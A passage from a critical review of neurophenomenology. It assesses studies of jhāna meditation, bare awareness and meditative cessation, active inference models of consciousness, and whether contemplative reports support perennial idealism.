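Another result from an earlier study of one person did not carry over. Yang and colleagues found that the overall strength of wave-like patterns of activity spanning the cortex fell until about the fifth jhāna and then partly recovered, whereas the earlier study had found that it increased. They suggest that the earlier result may have been peculiar to that person. Testing this requires a group, because many recordings of one meditator can show only what is typical of him.

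The researchers found a correlation of 0.80 between a combination of brain measures and a combination of ratings. Meditators with more local coordination towards the back of the brain tended to report steadier, wider attention, and those with more at the front reported more thoughts and sensations. However, the analysis finds the combinations that correlate most strongly, so the correlation would probably be weaker in a new group of meditators. The meditators also rated all eight states from memory at the end of the recording, which lasted over half an hour on average.

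A more basic problem with the design is that the jhānas always came in the same order, so people had been lying still the longest by the eighth. Some of the change from the first jhāna to the eighth could come from drowsiness or discomfort. The ordinary tasks lasted only eight minutes, so they can't rule this out. A half-hour counting task would be tedious but would make a better comparison.

Yang and colleagues also compared their results with a large database of published brain maps. Activity during jhāna resembled the maps for attention and planning, but not the maps for emotion and mood. Yet meditators describe the early jhānas as intensely joyful. Yang and colleagues emphasise the lower match with negative emotions, but the mismatch with reported joy also needs explaining. The joy of deep concentration may differ from the emotions people feel in ordinary experiments, or the database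 may be a poor guide to what meditators feel. More detailed interviews about the early jhānas would be a good first step.

They also argue that their results challenge workspace theory, because awareness stayed vivid while activity at the front of the brain fell. This conclusion is too strong. Lower local coordination doesn't show that the prefrontal cortex stopped broadcasting information, and the meditators could still press buttons and remember the states well enough to rate them. The study isn't decisive against integrated information theory either, because it didn't measure phi.

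### A theory that draws on meditation

Varela hoped that mathematics would eventually connect descriptions of experience with brain activity. Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025), in *A beautiful loop*, try to make this connection using active inference, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and acts to reduce its uncertainty about the world.

A central idea in active inference is precision, which is how much weight the brain gives to a prediction or a signal. Suppose you expect your ringing phone to be 10 degrees to your right, but it sounds as if it is at 30 degrees. In the simplest case, the best estimate is a weighted average:

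estimate = (weight of expectation × 10 + weight of sound × 30) / total weight

The estimate is 25 degrees if the sound gets three times the weight of the expectation, and 20 degrees if they get equal weight. Changing the weights can therefore change what you perceive even when the signal stays the same.

Laukkonen and colleagues propose three conditions for consciousness:

1. **A world model.** The system simulates a world, which determines what it can know and act on.
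2. **Competition.** Many possible interpretations compete to enter the model, and the winners are those that fit together and reduce uncertainty in the long run. When you hear a voice and see lips moving in time with it, for example, one speaking person explains both.
3. **Epistemic depth.** The system shares its conclusions with all its own layers again and again, so that the world model comes to contain the knowledge that it exists.

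The theory adds a further model that sets the precision at every layer. It also distinguishes epistemic depth from self-consciousness, so it allows someone to lose the sense of self and remain aware. Meditation is useful to the theory's supporters because it may separate things that normally occur together. If a meditator reports vivid awareness with very few thoughts, a supporter can say that little has won the competition while epistemic depth is still high.

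*Towards an active inference account of deep meditative deconstruction* applies the framework to jhāna. It treats the release of mental tension as a drop in the precision of beliefs at one level, which moves the brain's inferences down to a simpler level. As this repeats, experience becomes less abstract and more peaceful. The account fits what many meditators describe, but it began from an advanced meditator's practice, so the fit doesn't test it independently.

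To test the theory properly, researchers would need to estimate epistemic depth without asking people how aware they feel, and they have no established way to do this yet. *Awareness of being*, which models how meditators monitor their own attention, suggests one possible basis for epistemic depth but calls the connection speculative. *Active Inference as a Computational Framework for Consciousness* argues more generally that theories of this kind need refinement before they describe an actual process.

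With such a measure, several results would count against the theory:

- The measure fails to predict how clear and vivid new meditators say their awareness is.
- People report vivid experience while a drug or stimulation blocks the sharing of conclusions between layers.
- The sharing continues under an anaesthetic that leaves people with no experience, as far as anyone can tell afterwards.

Researchers would have to make these predictions before they see the meditators' reports, because they can adjust the precision at every layer of the model to fit almost any report.

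Even if the theory passed these tests, "knowledge" could have the same double meaning that Chalmers finds in "representation". A computer can store a list of all its files that includes the list itself, and Laukkonen and colleagues have not yet explained why that kind of knowledge would come with experience. They ask whether active inference can *model* consciousness, which is a more modest goal than explaining it.

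### Whether this is a remedy for the hard problem

Critics say that neurophenomenology gives us finer correlations without narrowing the explanatory gap. For example, the pilot study found that frontal synchrony accompanied a feeling of readiness in four people, but we can still ask why synchrony feels like that, or like anything at all.

Varela himself criticised neuroscientists for assuming that brain activity explains an experience if the two look alike. Lutz and Thompson come close to doing this when they match unbroken synchrony with a feeling of continuity, and a break in synchrony with a feeling of interruption. The brain could represent continuity without its own activity being continuous. Varela answered that trained observers make the link more secure because they establish the facts about experience as carefully as neuroscientists establish the facts about the brain. That gives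 us better reason to trust the correlation, but it doesn't show that the brain activity explains the experience.

Another complaint is that the aim of "naturalizing" experience is unclear. Lutz's *The Explanatory Gap, to Close or to Bridge* discusses a 1999 proposal to reconstruct careful descriptions of experience using the principles of cognitive science, with mathematics as the link. "Reconstruct" could mean deducing experience from brain science, which conflicts with Varela's claim that experience is irreducible, or finding mathematics that describes both, which is realistic but less ambitious. Chalmers already thinks that the structure of experience matches the structure of the information the brain makes available for report. Varela agreed, and added that someone has to study the experience side properly.

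Defenders reply that Varela never meant to answer Chalmers's question. *Neurophenomenology, an Ongoing Practice of/in Consciousness* (2012) says that he offered a remedy, not a theory, and that it is wrong to call him an idealist, a dualist or an identity theorist. Varela described the task as "finding meaningful bridges between two irreducible phenomenal domains". Lutz and Thompson likewise separate the practical problem of relating reports to brain data from the metaphysical problem of how consciousness fits into nature. They want to make progress on the practical problem, and think the metaphysical one rests on a mistaken opposition between mind and matter.

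This position is coherent, but anyone who still wants to know why brain activity comes with experience needs a reason to stop asking. Lutz and Thompson offer a philosophical argument about mind and matter, which no brain recording supports. Researchers can use the method without accepting that argument, since a physicalist can follow all five steps while denying that experience is irreducible.

The programme has so far produced better data and some modest explanations. It helps explain why the same person responds to a picture quickly on one trial and slowly on the next, and it may show which brain changes accompany losing the sense of self. It hasn't explained why there is any experience to describe. Varela also warned against expecting completely new insights into the brain's mechanisms. He thought the main benefit would be a science in which people could recognise their own experience.

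Mutual constraint is still mostly one-sided. Petitmengin and Lachaux (2013), who work within the programme, acknowledge in *Microcognitive science* that it has run into practical difficulties. In the pilot study and both jhāna studies, researchers used reports to interpret brain data much more than they used brain data to improve reports. A convincing example of brain data improving reports would be a recording that led meditators to notice a difference they had missed, which they could then report reliably without seeing the recording.

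## Examining reports of bare awareness and of no awareness at all

Some meditators say they have been aware while having almost nothing to be aware of. A few say they can switch awareness off and return minutes later, with no experience of the time in between. The first kind of report, if accurate, is evidence against theories that tie experience to thought, perception or a sense of self. If the second kind is accurate, experience can stop in a healthy person who is awake and has taken no drug. Comparing that person's brain before and during the gap should then help show what experience requires. Anaesthesia and sleep are harder to learn from because they change so much else in the brain at the same time.

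*Cessations of consciousness in meditation* (Laukkonen, Sacchet and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two kinds of report. It defines a cessation as an absence of all experience, with no later sense that anything happened during it, followed by a feeling of clarity and openness. Bare awareness may come just before or after a cessation, but not during one.

### Looking for the simplest experience

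The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants to explain the simplest kind of conscious experience before more complicated ones. His working hypothesis is that people can be conscious with no sense of time or place, no feeling of doing anything, no memory of who they are and no point of view. He calls this minimal phenomenal experience, though meditators more often call it "pure awareness".

Gamma and Metzinger (2021), in *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, used an online survey to ask meditators 92 questions about bare awareness. People who reported experiencing this chose one occasion and answered most questions by moving a slider between 0 and 100. Of 3,627 responses, 1,403 were complete enough to use. The median age was 52, 77% of respondents meditated regularly, and 63% answered in German. The most common practices were vipassana (44%), in which people observe sensations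 and thoughts as they come and go, and Zen (35%).

The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. They settled on 12 groups:

| Group | Something it asks about |
|---|---|
| Time, Effort and Desire | Whether time seemed to pass |
| Peace, Bliss and Silence | Feeling relaxed and at ease |
| Self-Knowledge, Autonomous Cognizance and Insight | Whether the experience seemed to know itself |
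| Wakeful Presence | Alertness and a sense of "now" |
| Pure Awareness in Dream and Sleep | Whether it happened in dreamless sleep |
| Luminosity | A brightness that was not visual |
| Thoughts and Feelings | Thoughts, mental images and emotions |
| Emptiness and Non-egoic Self-awareness | A void, and the absence of a self |
| Sensory Perception in Body and Space | Seeing objects or feeling movement |
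| Touching World and Self | A likeness to one hand touching the other |
| Mental Agency | Knowing that one could direct one's attention |
| Witness Consciousness | The presence of a passive observer |

Respondents gave their highest ratings to relaxation and well-being and their lowest to pain. When asked whether this was the simplest kind of conscious experience they knew, they gave a median answer of 80 out of 100.

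The 12 groups account for only 44% of the variation in people's answers. Different statistical rules gave between four and 14 groups, and Gamma and Metzinger chose 12 partly because they wanted to draw fine distinctions. Another survey might well produce a different set of groups.

### Whether anyone is aware of nothing

The survey does not show that awareness can occur without any content. Gamma and Metzinger allow for bare awareness that occurs alongside thoughts and perceptions, and some respondents clearly had both. Sandved-Smith (2025), in *A Computational Model of Minimal Phenomenal Experience (MPE)*, quotes descriptions that Metzinger collected. One person felt like a guard dog, with a heightened sense of sounds, smells and their own body, so their experience had content. Another wrote that "it is like seeing seeing, or awareness of being aware", which is closer to a description of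 awareness without content.

Silence, bliss and brightness are arguably contents too. *Without birth, without death* raises the same problem for brain research. If a meditator is both blissful and aware, it is hard to know which of the two a scanner has picked up.

Memory also makes these reports less reliable. People sometimes wake up sure that they were dreaming but unable to say what about. A meditator who remembers being aware, but not of anything in particular, may likewise have forgotten what they were aware of. Some respondents were describing events from years earlier, and Gamma and Metzinger find such memories puzzling because people normally remember an event as something that happened to *them*. If no sense of self was present at the time, the memory must have gained one later, so it is inaccurate in at least that respect.

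The survey also contained two almost identical questions about whether the experience was "radiant". About half of the respondents gave two answers that differed by more than 10 points on a 100-point scale. Small differences in wording may explain some of this. Many respondents had also spent years in traditions that have their own names for these states. Gamma and Metzinger acknowledge that this could have shaped the answers, and that some people seem to have picked their most dramatic experience instead of their barest.

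These reports are fairly good evidence that people can be aware with very little thought and almost no sense of self. This counts against theories on which every experience includes a story about oneself. The reports are much weaker evidence of awareness with no content at all.

Sandved-Smith tries to explain bare awareness using active inference. In his model, a system can form beliefs about its own processing as well as about the world. Awareness of awareness occurs when the system estimates how closely it is monitoring itself. He describes his claims as practical rather than metaphysical, and admits that relating features of experience to numbers in a model may sound like "mathematical story telling". He built the model from the reports, so its fit with them is not evidence that they are accurate. But the model suggests how someone who thinks the brain produces experience could make sense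 of bare awareness.

### Gaps of a few seconds

Brief cessations last a few seconds at most and usually happen spontaneously, deep in meditation. Almost everything known about the brain during them comes from one man, the meditation teacher Daniel Ingram, who had practised for about 23,000 hours. Researchers recorded his EEG in 29 sessions. He had 69 cessations and graded each for clarity. The researchers analysed 37 of the 46 he graded highest, excluding those too close to another cessation or to the start or end of a session.

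They located each cessation by an involuntary eye blink. In one session, Ingram also pressed a button after each of seven cessations. The median delay between blink and button was 3.6 seconds, so most of these cessations must have been shorter than that.

In *Neurophenomenological Investigation of Mindfulness Meditation “Cessation” Experiences Using EEG Network Analysis*, van Lutterveld, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) looked at alpha waves, which rise and fall about ten times a second. From about 21 seconds before a cessation, alpha waves in different parts of the brain became less and less coordinated. Coordination was lowest just after the cessation and recovered over the next 40 seconds. An earlier study of six cessations in two other people had found more coordination, but in much faster waves, and electrical signals from muscles can be mistaken for these.

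Van Lutterveld, Cahaly and colleagues (2026), in *Brain criticality and advanced meditation “cessation” events*, reanalyzed the same 37 events using another measure, which shows how much a signal's present fluctuations resemble its past ones. A value of 0.5 means random noise. Values close to 1 mean that fluctuations persist, which many researchers take as a sign that the brain is near a "critical point" between order and disorder. The measure's average across the brain began to rise about 11 seconds before a cessation and stayed high until about 24 seconds after it.

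Neither main analysis included the cessation itself, because the eye blink spoiled about six seconds of data. In the 2026 study, the researchers also cleaned up the recordings of 29 events to see what happened in between:

| Time from the start of the cessation | Average value |
|---|---|
| 3 to 1 seconds before | 0.86 |
| 1 second before to 1 second after | 0.81 |
| 1 to 3 seconds after | 0.96 |

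The last row is the best candidate for a measurement of the gap, but some gaps may already have ended by then. A high value also doesn't show that experience has stopped. Ingram's values were also raised for about 20 seconds after he became conscious again. Van Lutterveld and colleagues note that anaesthetics and psychedelic drugs both move the brain closer to the critical point, even though psychedelics make experience more intense.

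Ingram co-authored both papers, and only he could grade his cessations. The 2026 paper discloses that he also chairs a charity that has funded a co-author's laboratory and might benefit from publicity about the results. This doesn't make the recordings wrong, but another laboratory should repeat the work with participants who have no part in running the study.

Ordinary people have blank moments too. *Behavioral, experiential, and physiological signatures of mind blanking* reports that when people said their minds had been blank during a task, distant parts of the cortex were sharing less information. Their brains had also responded abnormally to what was on the screen, from the early stages of processing. Researchers disagree about whether a cessation is just this kind of blank. Van Lutterveld and colleagues object that blanks, unlike cessations, do not leave people feeling refreshed, but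 how someone feels after a cessation is weak evidence about what happened during it.

### Three men in a scanner

Extended cessation is rarer and more deliberate. Buddhist texts call it the "cessation of feeling and perception" and say that a master can enter it for up to seven days, during which nobody can wake them. Laukkonen and colleagues mention one unpublished recording of a person who intended to stay in the state for 90 minutes. Heart rate, breathing and EEG seemed steady throughout, except that the heart sped up by ten beats a minute after about 90 minutes. The person's eyes opened after 104 minutes. The body did not cool or slow down, although tradition says it should.

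Yang, Kadambi and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation*, published the first brain imaging study of the state in November 2026. They scanned three men, aged 32, 46 and 66, who estimated that they had meditated for at least 15,000, 9,000 and 35,000 hours. The 7-tesla fMRI scanner was powerful enough to show small structures deep in the brain. The procedure was as follows:

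1. Each man decided in advance to stay in cessation for about 15 minutes.
2. He pressed a button when he began to move towards the state, and again when he came out of it. Afterwards the men said that they had entered it within seconds of the first press.
3. He did this three times in a row, which gave about 45 minutes of recording. The researchers discarded the minute after the first press and the minute before the second.
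4. For comparison, he did the memory and counting tasks from the jhāna studies, for eight minutes at a time. Two of the men did each task twice and the youngest did each once.

The researchers divided the recordings into one-minute pieces and measured local synchrony in 498 regions. This is the measure of coordination between neighbouring points that the group study of jhāna also used. The main differences from the two tasks were these:

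| Region | Synchrony in cessation | What the region helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Left visual cortex and other areas at the back | Higher | Seeing |
| Right dorsomedial prefrontal cortex | Higher | Thinking about oneself and others |
| Brainstem areas that regulate the body | Higher | Breathing and heartbeat |
| Left insula | Lower | Feeling the state of the body |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | Lower | Judging whether things are good or bad |
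| Hippocampus | Lower | Forming and recalling memories |

Yang and colleagues conclude that experience can stop without the whole brain shutting down. They suggest, while calling the idea speculative, that the visual areas kept working but were cut off from the regions that normally turn their activity into experience. They also found that the pattern partly matched a map of receptors for histamine, a chemical involved in wakefulness, but the map came from other people's brains.

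### What the scans leave open

The most serious problem is that nobody can report a cessation while it is happening. The men said afterwards that there had been nothing, but they would have said the same if they had experienced something and formed no memory of it. Lower synchrony in the hippocampus fits this possibility rather well but does not establish it. The worry is real, because some patients under anaesthesia squeeze a researcher's hand during surgery and later remember nothing.

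The men also described in the questionnaire how they *typically* practise and experience cessation, not what happened during these particular scans, and two of them completed it only after data collection had ended. Their answers therefore cannot show that all nine runs contained a cessation, or that a cessation lasted for the whole of any run.

The researchers always scanned cessation last, after sessions of two other kinds of meditation. By then each man had been lying still for a long time and might have been drowsy or asleep. The researchers recorded heart rate and breathing but report no EEG, the usual way to tell whether someone is awake. The study therefore doesn't establish that the men were awake while having no experience.

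Synchrony is also different from the amount of activity, just as rowers can keep perfect time while barely pulling. Yang and colleagues say in their methods that higher synchrony should not be read as greater activation, yet they describe "increased activity" in their abstract. The difference matters for their main conclusion because activity could have fallen throughout the brain while neighbouring points in the visual cortex stayed synchronised. The study therefore cannot rule out a general shutdown.

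The comparison tasks create another difficulty, because recalling last week uses the hippocampus and both tasks require effort and silent speech. Someone who was peacefully aware and doing nothing might differ from someone doing these tasks in many of the same ways as someone in cessation. The group study of jhāna found a similar shift in synchrony from the front of the brain to the back in people who reported vivid awareness. Yang and colleagues reply that the lower synchrony in the hippocampus, insula and parts of the brainstem distinguishes cessation from deep absorption, but they have not compared the two states directly in the same people.

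The results also varied between the three men. In some of the deeper and higher-level regions, the oldest man's synchrony changed in the opposite direction from the group result. This may be because he enters cessation by a different technique, but three people are too few to separate the effect of technique from other differences between them.

### How three readers would interpret the results

This result is unsurprising if the brain produces experience, since the brain's organisation changed and experience apparently stopped. On that view, experience may depend on the regions where synchrony fell, which deal with feeling, value and memory. But the study provides little evidence about which neural theory is right. A workspace theorist can point to the lower synchrony in parts of the prefrontal cortex. A supporter of integrated information theory can say that neighbouring points in the visual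 cortex carry less information when they all do the same thing. Yang and colleagues also find their results broadly compatible with active inference.

A cessation is harder than bare awareness to reconcile with the belief that awareness is fundamental and never stops. Someone who holds that belief could answer that awareness continued but, without content or working memory, left nothing to recall. They could also answer that one person's stream of experience stopped while awareness in some wider sense continued. Researchers could at least investigate the first answer in these three men. The scans don't favor either answer over the view that experience ended.

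A sceptic would say that three men who had trained for years to reach a state without experience described the state they had trained for. They may have honestly mistaken dozing, or a few faint experiences they then forgot, for having no experience. Yang and colleagues themselves sometimes write as if experience had continued, for instance when they suggest that "experience during EC" becomes less embedded in memory. For now, the sceptic has the stronger case. The scans show that the men's brains behaved differently in this state than when they were counting or reminiscing, but they don't establish whether experience stopped.

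### A test that could separate the two

To separate a loss of experience from a loss of memory, researchers need to catch people before they have had time to forget, and to use measures that do not depend on memory at all. A study could go like this:

1. Recruit as many practitioners as possible, from more than one tradition. On different days and in random order, each spends the same length of time in extended cessation, in bare awareness and in a nap. Researchers record EEG throughout, so that they can recognise sleep.
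2. Interrupt half of the sessions at a random moment and ask at once what was there. Practitioners say that nobody can wake them, but Laukkonen and colleagues mention that some can choose a signal beforehand that will bring them back. The researchers would use that signal.
3. Offer separate answers for "nothing", "something, but I can't recall it", "awareness and nothing else" and "something specific". In Touch with Science's *What happens when your mind goes blank?* (2026) describes a study of 38 adults that already treated drawing a blank and being unable to recall as different answers.
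4. Let the other sessions run to the end, and then ask the same question.
5. In further sessions, measure the perturbational complexity index (PCI), the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse.
6. Take the same measurements from volunteers who have had a small dose of midazolam, a sedative that can leave people able to talk but unable to remember the conversation. This would show what experience without later memory looks like.

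Laukkonen and colleagues also propose playing startling sounds, or the person's own name, and recording how the brain reacts. The recordings would show how much the brain still processes. But sleeping and comatose brains also respond to some sounds, so a response would not prove that the person consciously heard anything.

The researchers should publish their predictions in advance. The main outcomes would point in different directions:

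| When interrupted | When asked at the end | PCI | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Something" | "Nothing" | High | They had experiences and forgot them. |
| "Nothing" | "Nothing" | Low, with no sign of sleep | Experience stopped. |
| "Nothing" | "Nothing" | High | Unclear. They may forget within a second or two, or a complex response may not require experience. |
| "Nothing" | "Nothing" | Low, with EEG signs of sleep | They fell asleep. |

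The second outcome would still not prove that experience was absent, because an experience could in principle vanish from memory before anyone could ask about it. But the same is true of dreamless sleep and deep anaesthesia, which researchers accept as unconscious states on similar evidence.

Researchers established the normal range of PCI using ordinary waking life and dreams, which are full of content, so a person who was aware of almost nothing might have a low score and still be conscious. The design includes sessions of bare awareness to test this possibility. If people who describe bare awareness as soon as they are interrupted have low scores, a low score during cessation would no longer show that experience had stopped.

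## Deciding what contemplative reports can show about the nature of reality

Many contemplatives think that in bare awareness they have discovered what the whole world depends on. The strongest argument on their side goes roughly as follows:

1. Practitioners in different traditions report awareness with no subject who has it and no object that it is about.
2. Their reports agree, across many centuries and several religions.
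3. They have trained for years to observe the mind, so we should trust them.
4. They report that this awareness has no limits in space or time and underlies everything else.
5. So awareness is fundamental.

Someone who thinks the brain produces experience could accept the first three premises. The conflict begins with premise 4, which concerns the world and not only the meditator's mind.

### Albahari's perennial idealism

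The philosopher Miri Albahari (2019), in *Perennial Idealism*, builds a whole theory of reality on reports of this kind. The name comes from Aldous Huxley's *The Perennial Philosophy* (1946), which collected mystical writings from 25 centuries. Albahari, in *Is Universal Consciousness Fit for Ground?*, sets out four tenets. In short, they are:

1. Everything we take to be the world depends on a single consciousness that belongs to nobody and has no place in space or time.
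2. This consciousness is the underlying nature of each of our minds.
3. We fail to notice it because we believe that we are separate selves, an illusion that desire keeps going.
4. Practice can destroy the illusion, and people then discover directly what they are.

Albahari finds the most explicit version of these ideas in Advaita Vedanta, a Hindu school that the eighth-century philosopher Shankara put into its classic form. She treats them as a hypothesis and supports them with philosophical argument as well as testimony.

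The philosophical case starts from the hard problem for physicalists and from panpsychists' difficulty explaining how minds combine or divide. Albahari blames this difficulty on the panpsychists' belief that basic consciousness always belongs to a subject. A subject is a private point of view, and she cannot see how these could merge or split. Subjects wouldn't need to merge or split if basic consciousness belonged to nobody. On her account, tables and neurons are how other subjects look from outside, and subjects surround one another like the cells of a honeycomb.

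If the four tenets are true, we would expect some people to discover this and say so, and Albahari argues that some have. Such reports make the philosophical case more credible, and a stronger philosophical case gives us more reason to take the reports seriously.

But the theory has a serious problem of its own, which Albahari calls the problem of the One and the Many. The basic consciousness is supposed to be undivided, yet the world contains many things. If those things are real, something exists besides the One, and the One is limited. If only the One is real, there are no pains, or even appearances of pain. Albahari replies that separate things exist only in relation to subjects, as the events in a dream exist only for the dreamer. But a nightmare still frightens the person having it, so we need to know how an undivided consciousness came to have dreamers at all. She also reports a challenge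 from Chalmers, who asks how something without structure could give rise to an orderly world. These difficulties look at least as hard as the combination problem, so the philosophical case supports the reports only modestly.

### Whether the reports agree

The passages that Albahari quotes sound alike. The Christian mystic Meister Eckhart (about 1260–1329) wrote that "my eye and God's eye are one eye". A text traditionally ascribed to the Sufi master Ibn Arabi tells readers that they are not other than Allah. The Mandukya Upanishad, one of the ancient Indian texts that Advaita is based on, describes a pure consciousness in which all awareness of the world disappears. Albahari claims that these passages can be read as describing the same thing, but she doesn't claim to have proved that they do.

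The mystics cited in Albahari's *The Mystic and the Metaphysician* (2019) agree partly because of how she chose them. She limits herself to "narrow" mystical experience, which by definition involves an underlying unity beyond the senses and the intellect. This excludes people who saw angels or met a God quite distinct from themselves. The mystics are also not fully independent of one another. Several belong to the Advaita tradition and know the same texts, while Eckhart and Ibn Arabi both lived in religious cultures that had absorbed late Greek philosophy about "the One". Albahari hesitates to use the Greek philosopher Plotinus because his writings may owe more to theory than to experience. The same doubt applies to Eckhart, who was a professional theologian.

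In 1978 the scholar of religion Steven Katz made a more general objection: "There are NO pure (i.e. unmediated) experiences." He meant that people's religious concepts help shape the experience itself, as well as how they describe it. On his view, a nun who has spent thirty years preparing to meet God has a different experience from a monk who has spent thirty years preparing for nirvana. Katz supports this by appealing to "the sorts of beings we are", but Albahari objects that this assumes what he has to prove.

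Robert Forman, another scholar of mysticism, replied to Katz by pointing to contentless states. He argued that if a person is awake but has no thoughts, images or sensations, the experience contains nothing for a culture to shape. Albahari similarly argues that cultural differences enter experience through the senses and thought, so without these, mystical experiences would have no obvious way to differ.

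Forman's reply shows that Katz's claim is not true by definition, but it works only if contentless states occur, and the survey evidence on bare awareness leaves this open. Even defenders of bare awareness disagree about what people are reporting. Forman calls contentless states relatively common and does not regard them as the ultimate goal. Albahari suspects that the people Forman describes still have a faint background sense of self. The philosopher Christian Coseru, in *From Phenomenology to First-person Phenomena and Back*, doubts that there could be an experience without a subject, since undergoing an experience requires that it be given to someone. He thinks that when meditators say the self disappeared, they have stopped treating it as a thing, and a more basic subjectivity remains.

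Contentless states are also a problem for premise 4. A state with no content can't include the thought that this is what the universe depends on. Either the meditator had such a thought or impression at the time, in which case her culture could have shaped it, or she added it afterwards. Albahari answers that consciousness with nothing in it would seem timeless and boundless by default, because nothing would mark the passing of time or the edge of a space. But not seeing any walls in a completely dark room is different from seeing that there are none.

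### The same practice, opposite conclusions

Advaita and Buddhism make the problem of agreement sharper, because their methods are so similar. Both train people to stop identifying with their thoughts, feelings and bodies, and both aim at a direct insight that there is no separate self. Yet they are usually taken to reach opposite conclusions about what is left:

| | What consciousness is | What the meditator discovers |
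|---|---|---|
| Advaita Vedanta | One, universal and unchanging | Her real nature is the consciousness on which everything depends. |
| Early Buddhism, as most scholars read it | A series of brief events, each dependent on conditions | No part of her is permanent, including her consciousness. |

The Buddha often said that consciousness depends on its objects to arise. Without a sound, there is no consciousness of that sound. Scholars of Theravada, the oldest surviving Buddhist school, take this as a claim about what consciousness is. Albahari takes it as practical advice, meant to stop people from building a self out of whatever they are conscious of. She points to a few discourses in which the Buddha describes a boundless, luminous consciousness, and to his saying that no one could escape the conditioned unless there were something unconditioned. She acknowledges that many philosophers reject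 this reading, and says Evan Thompson would be one of them.

If Albahari is wrong about the Buddha, two groups of experts with similar training contradict each other on the point at issue, and premise 2 fails. If instead both groups have the same experience and interpret it differently, premise 2 survives, but the experience itself doesn't show whether consciousness is one unchanging thing or a series of events. The groups must be getting their answers from somewhere else, such as scripture or argument.

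Buddhist philosophers did argue about it. Around the seventh century, Dharmakirti defended rebirth against Indian materialists by claiming that mind cannot arise from matter. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. The main cause of a thing must be of the same kind as the thing itself, as a pot comes from clay.
2. Awareness is not the same kind of thing as matter.
3. So the main cause of any moment of awareness is an earlier moment of awareness.
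4. So the first moment of awareness in a newborn's life also had an earlier one before it, which belonged to a previous life.

Dharmakirti allowed that the body affects the mind, much as water and heat affect a seed, so his view is compatible with the effects of brain damage and anaesthesia. The materialists answered that a mixture can gain a power its ingredients lack, as grain and yeast become intoxicating only when they ferment. Dharmakirti's first premise is close to Strawson's claim that experience cannot arise from wholly non-experiential matter. One can reply to both that we don't know enough about matter to rule out that possibility.

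This is an argument, not a report, so someone who has never meditated can judge it as well as someone who has. Even years of meditation would not reveal whether causes have to resemble their effects. If the argument succeeds, it also supports Dharmakirti's conclusion that each life continues a stream of separate moments, rather than the Advaita view that everyone shares one consciousness.

### From experience to reality

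One of Albahari's main witnesses is the Indian sage Ramana Maharshi (1879–1950). At sixteen he suddenly became afraid that he was about to die. He held his mouth shut and asked himself what the "I" was that would die, and he found an awareness that seemed not to depend on his body. He said later, "Even if this body is burnt, it will not be affected." We have no reason to doubt that it felt this way to him, but his brain was working throughout, so the experience could not show him whether this awareness would survive his body's death.

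Metzinger, who collected many of the best descriptions of bare awareness, warns against this kind of step. How an experience presents itself doesn't settle what exists, and an experience can come with an overwhelming sense of knowing without being knowledge. He proposes that bare awareness is the brain's representation of its own basic level of wakefulness. Wakefulness has no shape, colour or edges, so a representation of it might well seem boundless. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but it shows that premises 1 to 3 could all be true even if the brain produces consciousness.

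Thompson is more sympathetic to contemplatives. In *Waking, Dreaming, Being* (2015) he treats meditative experience as a source of knowledge about the mind, and he agrees with them that nobody can observe the world from outside consciousness. But he does not think it follows that everything is made of consciousness, and he finds no good evidence that consciousness can exist without a brain. One can therefore respect the reports, as he does, without accepting premise 4.

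Albahari accepts that contemplative evidence could show at most that people can have an experience, free of their culture's influence, in which consciousness *appears* fundamental. The appearance could still be a "brain-induced hallucination", and she relies on the philosophical case to rule that out.

Defenders of the contemplative argument often reply that science rests on experience too. Dayna Stimson, in *Contemplative Neuroscience*, quotes the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who wrote that even scientific knowledge is "gained from my own particular point of view". This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses meditators simply because their evidence is first-person, but it doesn't show that the things we learn about through experience are themselves experience. Astronomers learn about Jupiter by looking at it, or at pictures and readings, but the planet does not consist of their observations.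 They can also find out that they were wrong, for instance if Jupiter is not where they predicted, whereas it is hard to name anything that would show a meditator that she was wrong about what the universe depends on.

Critics say that meditation is bound to find that consciousness underlies everything because it examines only consciousness. Albahari replies that scientific methods are just as bound to find something that can be described from the outside, so neither side may assume that its method is the right one. In *Panpsychism and the Inner-Outer Gap Problem*, she asks why intellectual thought should be the "royal road" to understanding. It may not be, but people who have not had the experience can rely only on descriptions and arguments, and mystics often warn that their descriptions fail. Scientific American's *Can Mysticism Help Us Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* finds something contradictory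 in basing an explanation on experiences that supposedly can't be described.

The reports could still be evidence for perennial idealism, since Albahari is right that we should expect them if her theory is true. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the reports would be if the theory were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reports have a probability of 0.9 if perennial idealism is true and 0.6 if the brain produces consciousness. The second number is fairly high because human brains are much alike, and people in many religions have practised turning attention away from thoughts and sensations. The reports then multiply the odds by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 20 in favour of perennial idealism over emergence would end with 1.5 to 20, which raises its probability from about 5% to 7%. Another hundred reports of the same kind would add little,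 because similar brains could produce them all, just as similar visual systems give people everywhere the illusion that the moon is larger near the horizon.

Some idealists don't rely on evidence of this kind. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) defend a form of idealism in *Position*, but say that empirical data alone cannot decide between metaphysical views. They think we have to choose by coherence and simplicity.

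### When an experience changes what people believe

People who have had an overwhelming experience often come away with a new view of reality. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) measured beliefs about reality in people who were about to attend a psychedelic ceremony. Participants rated 13 statements, including one that mind is a fundamental quality of everything in the universe and another that there is only one reality and it is physical. Ratings of nine statements correlated closely enough to be combined into a single score for non-physicalist belief.

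The survey had 866 respondents, but only 122 of them appear in the main before-and-after comparison. The effect sizes below are the average change divided by how much the change varied from person to person:

| | People | After 4 weeks | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the comparison | 122 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| First psychedelic experience | 53 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

An effect of 0.33 is modest. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 63% of people would have moved away from physicalism and 37% towards it. Convinced materialists who shifted tended to become dualists or end up with no clear preference, and 37% of convinced dualists also ended up with no clear preference.

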